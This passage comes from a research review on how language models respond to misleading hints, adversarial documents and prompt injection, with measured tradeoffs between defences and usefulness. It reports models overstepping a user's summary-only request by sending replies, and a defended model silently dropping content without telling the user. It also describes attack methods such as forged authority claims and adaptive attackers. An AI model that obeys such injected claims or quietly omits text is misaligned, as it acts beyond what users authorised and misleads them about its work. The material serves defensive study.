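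This ability to tell helpful hints from adversarial ones disappeared when the prompt was wrong about which were helpful. o4-mini then adopted every adversarial hint and only 3% of the helpful ones. GPT-4o behaved nearly the same way, while GPT-4o-mini still adopted almost every hint. A description of a source's reliability is therefore also advice, and it can do more damage than the hints it describes.

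Helpful hints also made the models' programs fail more often, which prediction scores do not capture. With these hints, the share of programs that ran and produced a valid file fell from 84% to 77% for o4-mini and from 86% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini. With adversarial hints, o4-mini's share rose to 95%. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because deleting a variable is simpler than adding one.

The helpful and misleading hints for the artificial data are easier to tell apart than real advice would be. A program could get a perfect score on this part of the test without examining any data, by accepting every suggestion to add a variable and refusing every suggestion to delete one. An attacker could defeat such a program by suggesting a harmful addition.

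### Documents about health treatments

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health. Human assessors had already classified web documents on each question as helpful or harmful. The tests also used six kinds of adversarial document written by language models, including paraphrases of harmful pages, helpful pages with their facts reversed, and new articles supporting the wrong answer.

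The table gives the share of correct answers to neutrally worded questions when the model received one document.

| Document | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Paraphrased harmful page | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
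| Helpful page with facts reversed | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| New article for the wrong answer | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

Measured robustness depends heavily on the type of bad document used. GPT-5 gets more than two thirds of COVID-19 questions wrong when given new articles containing misinformation, but appears almost unaffected on the same questions when given only paraphrased pages. For GPT-4.1 on general health, the break-even share of bad documents is about 26% for paraphrases and 10% for new articles.

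The evidence that bad documents lower scores is much stronger than the evidence that good ones raise them. With only 27 general-health questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's score without documents runs from 74% to 100%, a range that includes its score with a helpful document. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better because their developers paid particular attention to it in training.

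The wording of a question alone can mislead a model. Without any document, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general-health questions correctly when the user's wording assumed the correct answer and 66.7% when it assumed the opposite.

Adding a helpful document restored some of the lost accuracy. When the user's wording agreed with the truth, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% of the general-health questions correctly with a new false article alone, 39% with a helpful document before the article, and 45% with the helpful document after it. With eight helpful passages and two bad ones, it answered nearly every question correctly. With two helpful passages and eight bad ones that were new articles, its accuracy fell to about 4%.

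An ordinary ranking program chose far worse mixtures. For general-health questions, about 94% of the passages it ranked in the top ten were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered 13% of the neutrally worded questions correctly. The ranking increased the share of adversarial documents, but they already made up about three quarters of the collection, so the result does not estimate what a search of the open web would return.

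### One bad item among twenty

The harm from mixed documents may not grow in proportion to the number of bad ones. In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted the Rescorla–Wagner model, an equation psychologists use to describe how animals learn to associate signals with outcomes. Let V be the influence of one kind of content on a model's answer, between 0 and 1. Under their simplifying assumptions, each additional item of that kind raises V by c(1 − V), where c is roughly constant when the total amount of context stays the same, so the first item has the largest effect.

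If c is 0.2 and V starts at 0, the first bad item raises V to 0.2, the second raises it to 0.36, and ten would raise it to 0.89. A filter that removes 90% of those ten items leaves V at 0.2, so it removes only 78% of their influence. The values are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out good items, which would pull V down.

Wang and colleagues built a collection of 7,600 questions and 45,300 short texts to test the equation. Some of the texts are bad, meaning they contain private data, fake news, hate speech or false facts. Answers worsened sharply with the first bad texts and more slowly after that. The quality of GPT-4o's responses fell by 23% when the researchers added one piece of fake news to twenty accurate texts.

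The health study, where two bad passages among ten did little damage, seems to contradict this, but the two studies scored different things. The health study scored yes-or-no answers, which can be correct even if the model takes a false detail from one passage. Wang and colleagues compared whole responses with a reference answer and checked them for inappropriate material, so a single repeated falsehood can lower the score.

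RW-Steering trains a model to label each text as appropriate or inappropriate and then answer, all in a single response. The training data include extra examples with at most three inappropriate texts, so that the model learns to cope when it fails to flag a few. The best trained model improved response quality by 39.8% on average across different mixtures of appropriate and inappropriate texts. Because the result is averaged over these mixtures, it does not show separately how consistency and robustness changed.

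### Correct examples and meaningless text

Information can do harm even when every statement in it is true. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from worked examples in the prompt. In one test, models used 32 labelled examples to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers changed some examples from "I can say this film is wonderful", labelled positive, to "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative, so every example was still correct.

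Changing all 32 examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 100 random runs. Some models did worse than with no examples. Replacing examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" reduced accuracy much less. Qiu and colleagues infer that the models had learned from the examples to expect reversals, rather than losing track of the task.

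Leaving a few examples unchanged protected Llama 2 7B considerably. It scored 88.2% with 8 of the 32 examples unchanged and 72.9% with 4 unchanged. When those 4 came first, with all the changed examples nearer to the question, it scored only 58.1%.

Larger and newer models were more resistant. The performance of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models on the film reviews barely changed. Even unaltered examples did not always help on a harder test of logical reasoning. Gemma 4 31B answered 87.3% of the hardest questions correctly without examples, 85.9% with eight unaltered examples, and 84.6% after the researchers added distracting facts to all eight and shuffled their order. These differences are small, but they show why an experiment has to measure how much supposedly helpful context improves performance.

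Text with no meaning can also change answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions per benchmark and sampled 20 answers to each question with the invented words and 20 without. Average accuracy usually changed little because improvements on some questions offset losses on others.

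Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 40% on ten of them, rises from 40% to 90% on another ten, and stays the same on the rest. Its average accuracy does not change. The average size of the change across all 100 questions, which Zhang and colleagues call instability, is 10 points. The average loss on the worst-affected tenth, which they call worst-tail degradation, is 50 points.

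| Model and benchmark | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, science (GPQA) | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, science (GPQA) | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the last two columns exclude variation from repeated sampling alone. Different models failed on different questions. The correlation between their changes on MMLU-Pro averaged zero, so testing one model would not show which questions were fragile for another.

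Reasoning before answering reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Some training made the problem worse. Gemma 4 12B was more accurate after its developers trained it to follow instructions, but its loss on the worst tenth of an older version of the benchmark rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

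Adding any text can turn some correct answers wrong, so the misleading hints in MIST do not cause every flip. Subtracting the flip rate with irrelevant text of the same length would give a better estimate of the hints' effect. Average accuracy with irrelevant text cannot be used for this correction, because answers that become correct offset those that become wrong.

### What has improved, and what fixed tests miss

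Some newer models are more robust than older ones, with little or no loss of consistency. In MIST, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.7% with misleading hints, compared with 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, while their scores differed by less than one point both with correct hints and with no hint. Larger models often do better on both measures, partly because they know more answers. The Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 70.9% with misleading hints and 93.2% with correct hints, compared with 32.3% and 55.9% for the model with 0.5 billion. But misleading hints lowered the larger model's accuracy by 13.8 points from its own baseline, compared with 7.2 points for the smaller model.

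Such comparisons prove that the weaker model or method was not on the frontier for that set of questions and contexts. They do not show how far the frontier extends, or whether a better method could remove the tradeoff.

Accuracy on a fixed set of misleading texts is only an upper bound on worst-case robustness. GPT 5.5 switched to a wrong answer on 10.5% of the questions in MIST that it could answer alone. If an attacker could try ten differently worded hints on each question, and each hint had an independent 10.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 67% of the questions. The true figure would probably be lower, because the model would tend to answer the same questions correctly whatever the hint. The fixed test cannot show where the figure lies between 10.5% and 67%.

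An adaptive attacker would also change the hints after seeing which ones failed. Zhang and colleagues cite work that used an automated search to generate distracting text, which strongly reduced models' performance. Testing a training method such as SCOPE in the same way would require running a new search against the trained model and checking just as carefully that the model still uses correct hints. Even if that search found nothing, a better one might still succeed.

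## Prompt injection: impossibility arguments and the measured cost of defences

Unlike a misleading hint, which gives a model a wrong answer, a hostile instruction gives it a different task. Hostile instructions are the hardest kind of bad context to filter out because useful text is full of legitimate instructions, such as requests for replies in emails, commands to run in manuals, and obligations in contracts. An agent that ignored every instruction in the material it reads would be immune to prompt injection, but it could not do much of the work people want from it.

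Suppose an agent handles travel refunds, and someone emails it that the department head has approved a claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use this example to challenge the usual description of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. The message is a statement, not an instruction, and if it is true, the agent should pay. A defence that stops the email from affecting the agent's actions blocks genuine refunds along with fraudulent ones.

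### Claims that an agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, a transfer of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms cover the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. A laboratory may send a patient's test results to her doctor but not to her employer. For an agent's actions, the conditions include what the user has authorised.

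An attacker can lie about any of the facts an agent uses to judge a request. If the agent cannot check claims of authority, it will carry out some attacks if it accepts them and refuse some genuine requests if it rejects them. Even when the agent knows who sent a request, it must still judge whether the action serves the user. For example, an email may ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and might leave. The agent should confirm if this is true, but an attacker could invent the same reason to get the meeting confirmed.

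The formal version compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has made the situation look the same. The agent's chance of carrying out the attack and its chance of blocking the legitimate action add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. This is the total variation bound at a distance of zero.

The argument fails when the agent can verify a claim outside the text. If it looks up the approval in the company's expense system, it has different information in the genuine and forged cases. A digital signature or a question to the user can also separate the two. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and note that their theorem does not prove that indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment. They expect such cases to remain common because attackers can invent any claim, while each check covers only some.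 A signature can confirm who wrote an email, but not whether the client is about to leave. The word "always" in their title rests on the expectation that such cases will remain common.

The theorem also does not determine the average error. If 999 of 1,000 unverifiable claims are genuine, an agent that accepts them all makes one mistake in a thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistake does.

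### An experiment with paired emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails to test how models handle such claims. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one version, the sender falsely claims that the email assistant already has permission to reply. In the neutral version, the sender makes an ordinary request or mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains phrases typical of prompt injection. The user had asked the assistant either to summarise the emails or to reply to them. If asked only to summarise, the assistant should send nothing.

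The table shows how often two models sent a reply. SecAlign is a version of Llama that Meta trained to resist prompt injection.

| User's request and type of email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summarise, false claim of authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply, email claiming authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

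When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign replied to 88.2% of the emails with false claims, compared with 54.0% for the original model. The claims raised these rates by only three or four points, so both models often ignored the limits of the user's request even without them, and SecAlign did so more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training targeted the typical wording of injections, which these emails lack. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it does not establish that such training usually has this effect.

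SecAlign also did worse at reporting attacks. Both models were asked to summarise 4,300 emails containing injections written by people and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent a reply, but SecAlign flagged 54.6% of the injections, compared with 89.8% for the original model.

Separate detectors could not recognise the false claims either. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, an injection classifier, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two types of email apart. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers received only the email, but whether a claim is true depends on what the user has authorised.

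More information about the user's wishes made the models more robust. In 300 further scenarios, a user delegated a limited task to an agent, and a later message asked for something outside that task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no record of earlier dealings, but 7.0% after it had handled one to ten legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. The models still carried out at least 93% of legitimate requests, so the gain in robustness did not reduce consistency.

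An explicit rule helped even more. Each of 100 email threads paired an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, these rates fell to 12% and 0%.

These tests used fixed messages. In a sample of 150 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply to the original emails in 0.67% of cases, but an automated attacker that could revise its emails after each failure succeeded in 96.7%. The emails that worked best against Claude also succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 without changes. The assistant had instructions to send appropriate replies without asking the user, which removed user approval, the simplest outside check.

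### The Defense Trilemma

Another impossibility result concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no wrapper can be continuous, utility-preserving and complete at once. A continuous wrapper turns similar prompts into similar prompts, a utility-preserving one leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and a complete one makes every prompt safe.

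The theorem assumes a space X of prompts and a continuous function f that scores how badly the model behaves on each prompt. Prompts that score below a threshold τ are safe, those that score above it are unsafe, and both kinds must exist. X must be connected, meaning it does not divide into separate pieces. It must also be Hausdorff, a condition that holds in any space with a measure of distance. If the wrapper D is a continuous function from X to X that leaves every safe prompt unchanged (D(x) = x), then it also leaves unchanged some prompt z that is exactly at the threshold (f(z) = τ), so it is not complete.

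Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and τ is 0.5. The wrapper leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But the failure can be very small. A wrapper that replaces every x above 0.5 with 1 − x is continuous, leaves all safe prompts unchanged, and makes every other prompt safe except 0.5 itself. That exception does not matter if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless.

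Bhatt and colleagues also prove stronger results under further assumptions. If scores change by at most L per unit of distance and the wrapper stretches distances by at most a factor K, a prompt at distance δ from z still scores at least τ − LKδ after rewriting. In the example, rewriting lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.49, which is only just safe. A whole region stays above the threshold after rewriting if the score rises away from z faster than ℓ(K + 1), where ℓ is the fastest rate at which the wrapper's changes alter the score. This condition cannot hold if ℓ equals L, as it does in the example.

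Real prompts are finite strings of tokens with nothing in between, so they do not form a connected space. The paper itself gives an example of a disconnected space with only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. In that example, a wrapper that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one has all three properties.

Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of measured scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. But the prompt z that the theorem then guarantees may lie between real strings, where no attacker can use it. They also prove separately that, on finite sets, a complete and utility-preserving wrapper must turn two different prompts into the same one. This happens whenever a filter replaces a hostile prompt with a harmless one that it would also have let through. The attack still fails, but it can't be detected from the prompt the model receives, so any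 logging has to happen before the replacement.

Many defences are also not continuous, so the theorem does not cover them. For example, a filter that rejects every prompt above a cutoff can accept one prompt and reject another that is almost identical. In one test, the researchers scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour on 82 types of prompt arranged on a grid, of which 66 were unsafe. A simulated wrapper that could move each unsafe prompt by only one grid step left 55 types unsafe, while one that could move them eight steps left none.

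The theorem does not limit training either, because training changes the score f instead of adding a wrapper. If no prompt scores above the threshold after training, the theorem's assumption that unsafe prompts exist no longer holds. Bhatt and colleagues report that none of the prompts they tested on GPT-5 Mini scored above a threshold of 0.5.

The proofs were checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The theorem therefore follows from its assumptions, but Lean cannot check whether those assumptions describe real prompts. The theorem also treats safety as a fixed property of each prompt, whereas the safety of the refund email depends on whether the department head approved the claim.

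### Executing, processing and ignoring

Researchers have to measure whether existing defences make models less useful, but most tests of prompt injection record only whether a model obeyed the injected text. A model that translates a hostile sentence along with the rest of a document gets the same score as one that leaves the sentence out. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark that tells these responses apart.

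In one type of case, the model has to list the universities named in a text that contains an inserted question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that ignores the question lists only the other universities, one that processes it as part of the text also lists Stanford, and one that executes it answers "California".

The benchmark has 1,168 cases: 310 involve extracting names, 307 counting them, 278 translating a text and 273 editing one. In the translation and editing cases, processing the inserted question means translating it or keeping it in the document. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations: 15 models, 25 variants of these with different amounts of reasoning, and 8 versions with defences. Security, which corresponds to robustness, is the share of cases in which the model did not execute the question. Fidelity, which corresponds to consistency, is the share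 in which the model did not ignore it.

| Configuration | Security | Fidelity | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% | 60.4% |
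| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 63.4% | 90.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 87.3% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 74.0% | 83.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | 94.9% | 84.6% | 75.2% |

No configuration came close to 100% on both measures. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. The two SecAlign models had the highest security, 99.3%, with a fidelity of 71.0% to 73.9%.

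The definition of fidelity makes this tradeoff look steeper than it is. A model that answers only "California" has not ignored the question, so the case counts towards fidelity even though the model failed at its task. The last column of the table better shows how much text the models kept. By that measure, SecAlign improved the larger Llama model from 57.1% to 70.1% while almost eliminating executions. The defended model ignored the question in about 339 cases, but the undefended model had executed the question in 261 of those.

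Larger models were not reliably better on both measures. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama's fidelity from 92.3% to 96.5% but lowered its security from 50.9% to 47.8%. Among the Claude models, security rose from 69.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 85.2% for Opus 4.6, while fidelity fell from 77.3% to 67.7%. Gemma 3 improved on both measures between its 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions, by at most about two points.

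Reasoning before answering made models more secure with little loss of fidelity. On average, low, medium and high reasoning raised security by 6.3, 9.1 and 12.6 points, and lowered fidelity by 1.3, 0.7 and 0.9 points. GPT-5.4 improved on both measures at its highest setting, so without reasoning it was not on the security-fidelity frontier. The effect varied between models, and low reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 worse on both measures.

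The task mattered as much as the model. Across all configurations, models executed the inserted question in 37.2% of editing cases and 10.7% of extraction cases. They also ignored it more often when editing (32.5%) than when extracting (12.9%). Models handled plain questions best, processing 73.3% of them without executing them. Adding wording typical of attacks lowered this share to between 41% and 62%, depending on the wording.

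Hermon and colleagues also ran 252 tests in which an agent found the inserted text in a tool's output. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never executed it, and their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. The undefended Llama models did worse on both measures, scoring about 73% on security and 41% to 44% on fidelity. SecAlign 70B scored 98.0% on security but only 31.7% on fidelity. In 122 of the 252 tests, it dropped the text without telling the user, which GPT-5.4 did once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Dropping text does less harm when the agent reports it, because the user can go back to the original.

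These tests all used fixed questions, so the security figures are only upper bounds on robustness.

### Training a model to keep the text

Defences that are almost equally secure can treat injected text very differently. DefensiveTokens, which places five special tokens before the input, made Llama 3.1 8B nearly as secure as SecAlign did. Of the 574 injected questions that the undefended model had executed, the model with SecAlign processed 54.0% as data and ignored 36.6%, while the model with DefensiveTokens processed 26.8% as data and ignored 60.3%.

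SecAlign trains a model to prefer responses that do not follow injected text, but it does not reward keeping that text when the task requires it. Hermon and colleagues further trained the 8-billion-parameter version with direct preference optimisation, the method behind SCOPE, to prefer processing the inserted question over ignoring it, and ignoring it over executing it. The 754 training cases covered extraction, counting and translation, but not editing.

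| Test | Model | Executed | Ignored | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 new cases of the trained tasks | SecAlign 8B | 0.0% | 17.7% | 73.8% |
| | With the added training | 0.0% | 9.2% | 83.0% |
| 273 editing cases | SecAlign 8B | 1.1% | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| | With the added training | 0.7% | 16.8% | 80.6% |

The model processed 80.6% of questions on editing, a task that was new to it, up from 43.2%, and executions did not increase. Most of SecAlign's omissions in this test were therefore avoidable and came from a training goal under which ignoring and processing a question were equally good. The experiment used one starting model and the same kind of inserted question in training and testing, so it does not show how the retrained model would respond to other attacks.

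### When to drop a suspicious passage

If a system can only keep or drop a suspicious passage, the better choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let h be the probability that the passage is harmful, C_sec the cost of keeping a harmful passage, and C_fid the cost of dropping a harmless one. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of h × C_sec, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − h) × C_fid. Dropping is therefore cheaper when

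h > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

This is the same comparison of gain and loss that sets the alignment threshold for a choice between two actions.

Suppose a translation service loses 50 when it omits a sentence but only 5 when a sentence is hijacked, because an editor would notice and correct it. The threshold is 50/55, so the service should drop a passage only if it is more than 91% likely to be harmful. Suppose a payment agent loses 10 through delays when it ignores a genuine request and 10,000 when it obeys a forged one. Its threshold is 10/10,010, so it should ignore any request that is more than about 0.1% likely to be forged.

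If a passage has a 5% chance of being harmful, the translator should keep it and the payment agent should drop it. The translator's expected loss is 0.25 if it keeps the passage and 47.5 if it drops it. The payment agent's expected loss is 500 if it keeps the passage and 9.5 if it drops it. Hermon and colleagues conclude that no fixed policy is best for every deployment. A more capable model may estimate h better, but it cannot determine the losses. Hermon and colleagues also point out that real systems have other options, such as asking the user, which can be better than either keeping or dropping the passage.

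The value of h depends partly on how common hostile text is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 90% of hostile requests and 1% of harmless ones. A flagged request has an 8% chance of being hostile, and an unflagged one has a 0.01% chance. The payment agent should act only on unflagged requests, while the translator should ignore the detector.

### Defences that learn surface cues

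Some defences detect superficial features of attacks, which makes them reject harmless text. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless questions in the same prompt and measured how often models refused to answer each one. They tested Llama 3 and Mistral with two training-based defences, SecAlign and the earlier StruQ. The results for general-knowledge questions follow.

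| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | Accuracy on first | Accuracy on second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

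In the training data for such defences, the hostile instruction often comes late in the prompt. The models seem to have learned to treat whatever comes second as suspect, even a harmless question.

Certain words also set off false alarms. LakeraGuard, a filter that checks prompts before a model reads them, rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 58.5% of a set of 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. The words explain only part of this difference, because LakeraGuard still rejected 47.7% of the set after Li and colleagues removed those words. Removing them had a larger effect on a filter from ProtectAI, whose rejections fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. Mistral with the SecAlign defence refused none of the 113 prompts.

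Li and colleagues also conclude that the defences reduce accuracy on topics missing from their training data. Most of the averages they cite match those for both questions in the first experiment, so they include refusals to answer the second question. Accuracy on the first question alone gives a cleaner estimate. For Llama 3, it still fell substantially, by 8 points with StruQ and 13 points with SecAlign.

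A defence that relies on surface cues can also miss attacks that lack them, as Prompt Guard did with the false claims of authority. Such a defence is not on the frontier, because a defence that used the right features could stop more attacks and reject fewer harmless prompts.

### How often models meet hostile text

Text written to instruct AI systems is rare on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. It confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, across 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample. A search for known phrases misses injections worded differently, so the true number is higher.

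The team confirmed that 12,075 of the 27,860 passages containing a listed phrase (43%) were real injections. Harmless matches included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google scanned the same public archive and reported in April 2026 that most matches from a simple search were harmless. A filter that blocked every page containing such phrases would often block pages that explain prompt injection.

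Many of the confirmed injections are not attacks on the user. Site operators themselves had placed about 81% of those found in the archive. Khodayari and colleagues added sites from two other search services, which brought the total to 15,387 injections, and sorted them by purpose, sometimes assigning an injection more than one. About 8,900 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce meaningless output. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, for example by asking AI companies not to train on it, and 3,100 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was an AI. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person. Only 13 were meant to obtain confidential information.

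Google also found mainly pranks, promotion and efforts to keep AI systems away, along with a few simple attempts to steal data or delete files. However, detections in its malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

Models seldom obeyed the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received a page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main text.

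These counts do not give the value of h for a particular agent. An archive of public pages leaves out email, private documents and most social media, and it does not show how often an agent reads each page. A scan of the web would also miss a fraudulent message sent directly to a company's payment agent.

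## Designs that limit the harm and keep the benefit

A system that reads untrusted text can limit the harm by answering without that text when it seems risky, by capping how much any one source affects the answer, or by finding out which sources deserve trust. Without any of these defences, a few bad passages can mislead a small model. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on checking factual claims against retrieved passages. One corrupted passage misled the model in 35.7% of cases, two in 54.0% and three in 72.0%.

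### Falling back on the baseline

The early-exit safeguard of Wynn and colleagues relies on where in a model bad context lowers accuracy. Researchers can read off a provisional answer after each layer. When the worked examples in a prompt have wrong labels, these answers tend to be most accurate at an intermediate layer and then get worse.

The safeguard therefore lets the model stop early. At each layer from the middle onwards, the system computes the probability of each possible answer and returns the most likely one as soon as its probability reaches a threshold λ. If no layer reaches λ, the system discards the context and returns the model's answer to the question alone. The system doesn't take answers from the first half of the layers because they often give wrong answers a high probability.

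To choose λ, the operator needs a calibration set of questions with known answers and contexts like those the system will receive. The loss on each question is 1 if the model is right without the context but the system is wrong with it, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The risk is the average loss, and the operator decides how much risk to tolerate.

A procedure called Learn-then-Test then checks each candidate threshold and approves it only if the calibration results would be very unlikely were the true risk above the limit. A correction for the number of candidates keeps the chance of approving any unsafe threshold below a chosen level, such as 5%. Certifying a small limit takes a lot of data. If context does no net harm in the calibration set, a simple version of the test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs about 2,400 questions to certify a limit of 0.05 for one threshold,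 and four times as many for 0.025.

Learn-then-Test requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work met this requirement by counting every negative loss as zero, which hides the benefit of good context. Wynn and colleagues instead add 1 to both the loss and the limit, then divide each by 2, which preserves all the information.

They tested the method on eight classification tasks with four Llama models and on a question-answering task with an older model, T5-Large. The measured risk stayed within the limit in every case. Rescaling the losses also saved computation. At a limit of 0.05, the classification models ran 53% fewer layers on average than with the earlier method.

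In the question-answering test, the system fell back on the baseline for 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. When it did so for a misleading passage, the answer without context was better than the early answer in 71% of cases. So the fallback was selective, but the system still used 97% of the misleading passages.

### What the early-exit guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the average loss, so gains from good context can offset losses from bad context. Suppose good context raises accuracy by 10 points, bad context lowers it by 60, and 10% of contexts are bad. Context then raises average accuracy by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 points. The system would meet the guarantee even if the limit on average loss were zero, but it would still lose 60 points whenever the context is bad.

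Counting negative losses as zero is more cautious, because gains no longer offset losses. But it also doesn't guarantee that risk stays within the limit on bad contexts alone, and Wynn and colleagues found cases where the risk on incorrect examples exceeded the limit under both methods. Ideally, an operator would set a separate limit for bad contexts, but contexts don't come labeled as good or bad.

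The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If the share of bad contexts in the example rises to 20%, context lowers average accuracy by 4 points. Wynn and colleagues kept the risk within its limit for many mixtures of good and bad examples, but recalibrated the threshold for each mixture. An attacker who writes new text after calibration breaks the assumption and can try to make the model confident in a wrong answer so that it never falls back. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no strong guarantee for specific worst-case prompts.

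A fallback is also only as good as the baseline, which can be very low on questions about recent news.

### Reading passages separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a design for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for passages and gives them to a model. RobustRAG limits the influence of each passage by having the model answer the question once for each passage, without seeing the others, and then combining the answers. A corrupted passage can therefore change only one of the answers being combined.

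Suppose a search returns ten passages about the year a bridge opened, and two are corrupted. Six of the eight honest passages lead the model to answer 1932, and the other two lead it to answer 1933. If both corrupted passages produce votes for 1933, 1932 still wins by 6 to 4. If the honest votes were split 5 to 3, the attacker could force a tie. In general, the answer is safe if its lead among the honest votes is larger than the number of corrupted passages. This holds whatever the corrupted passages contain, including instructions, because the proof depends only on the number of votes.

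The table shows how protection falls as corruption grows, assuming that each honest passage independently leads to the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise to the same wrong answer.

| Corrupted passages out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a guaranteed right answer | 97% | 91% | 80% | 58% | 26% | 0% |

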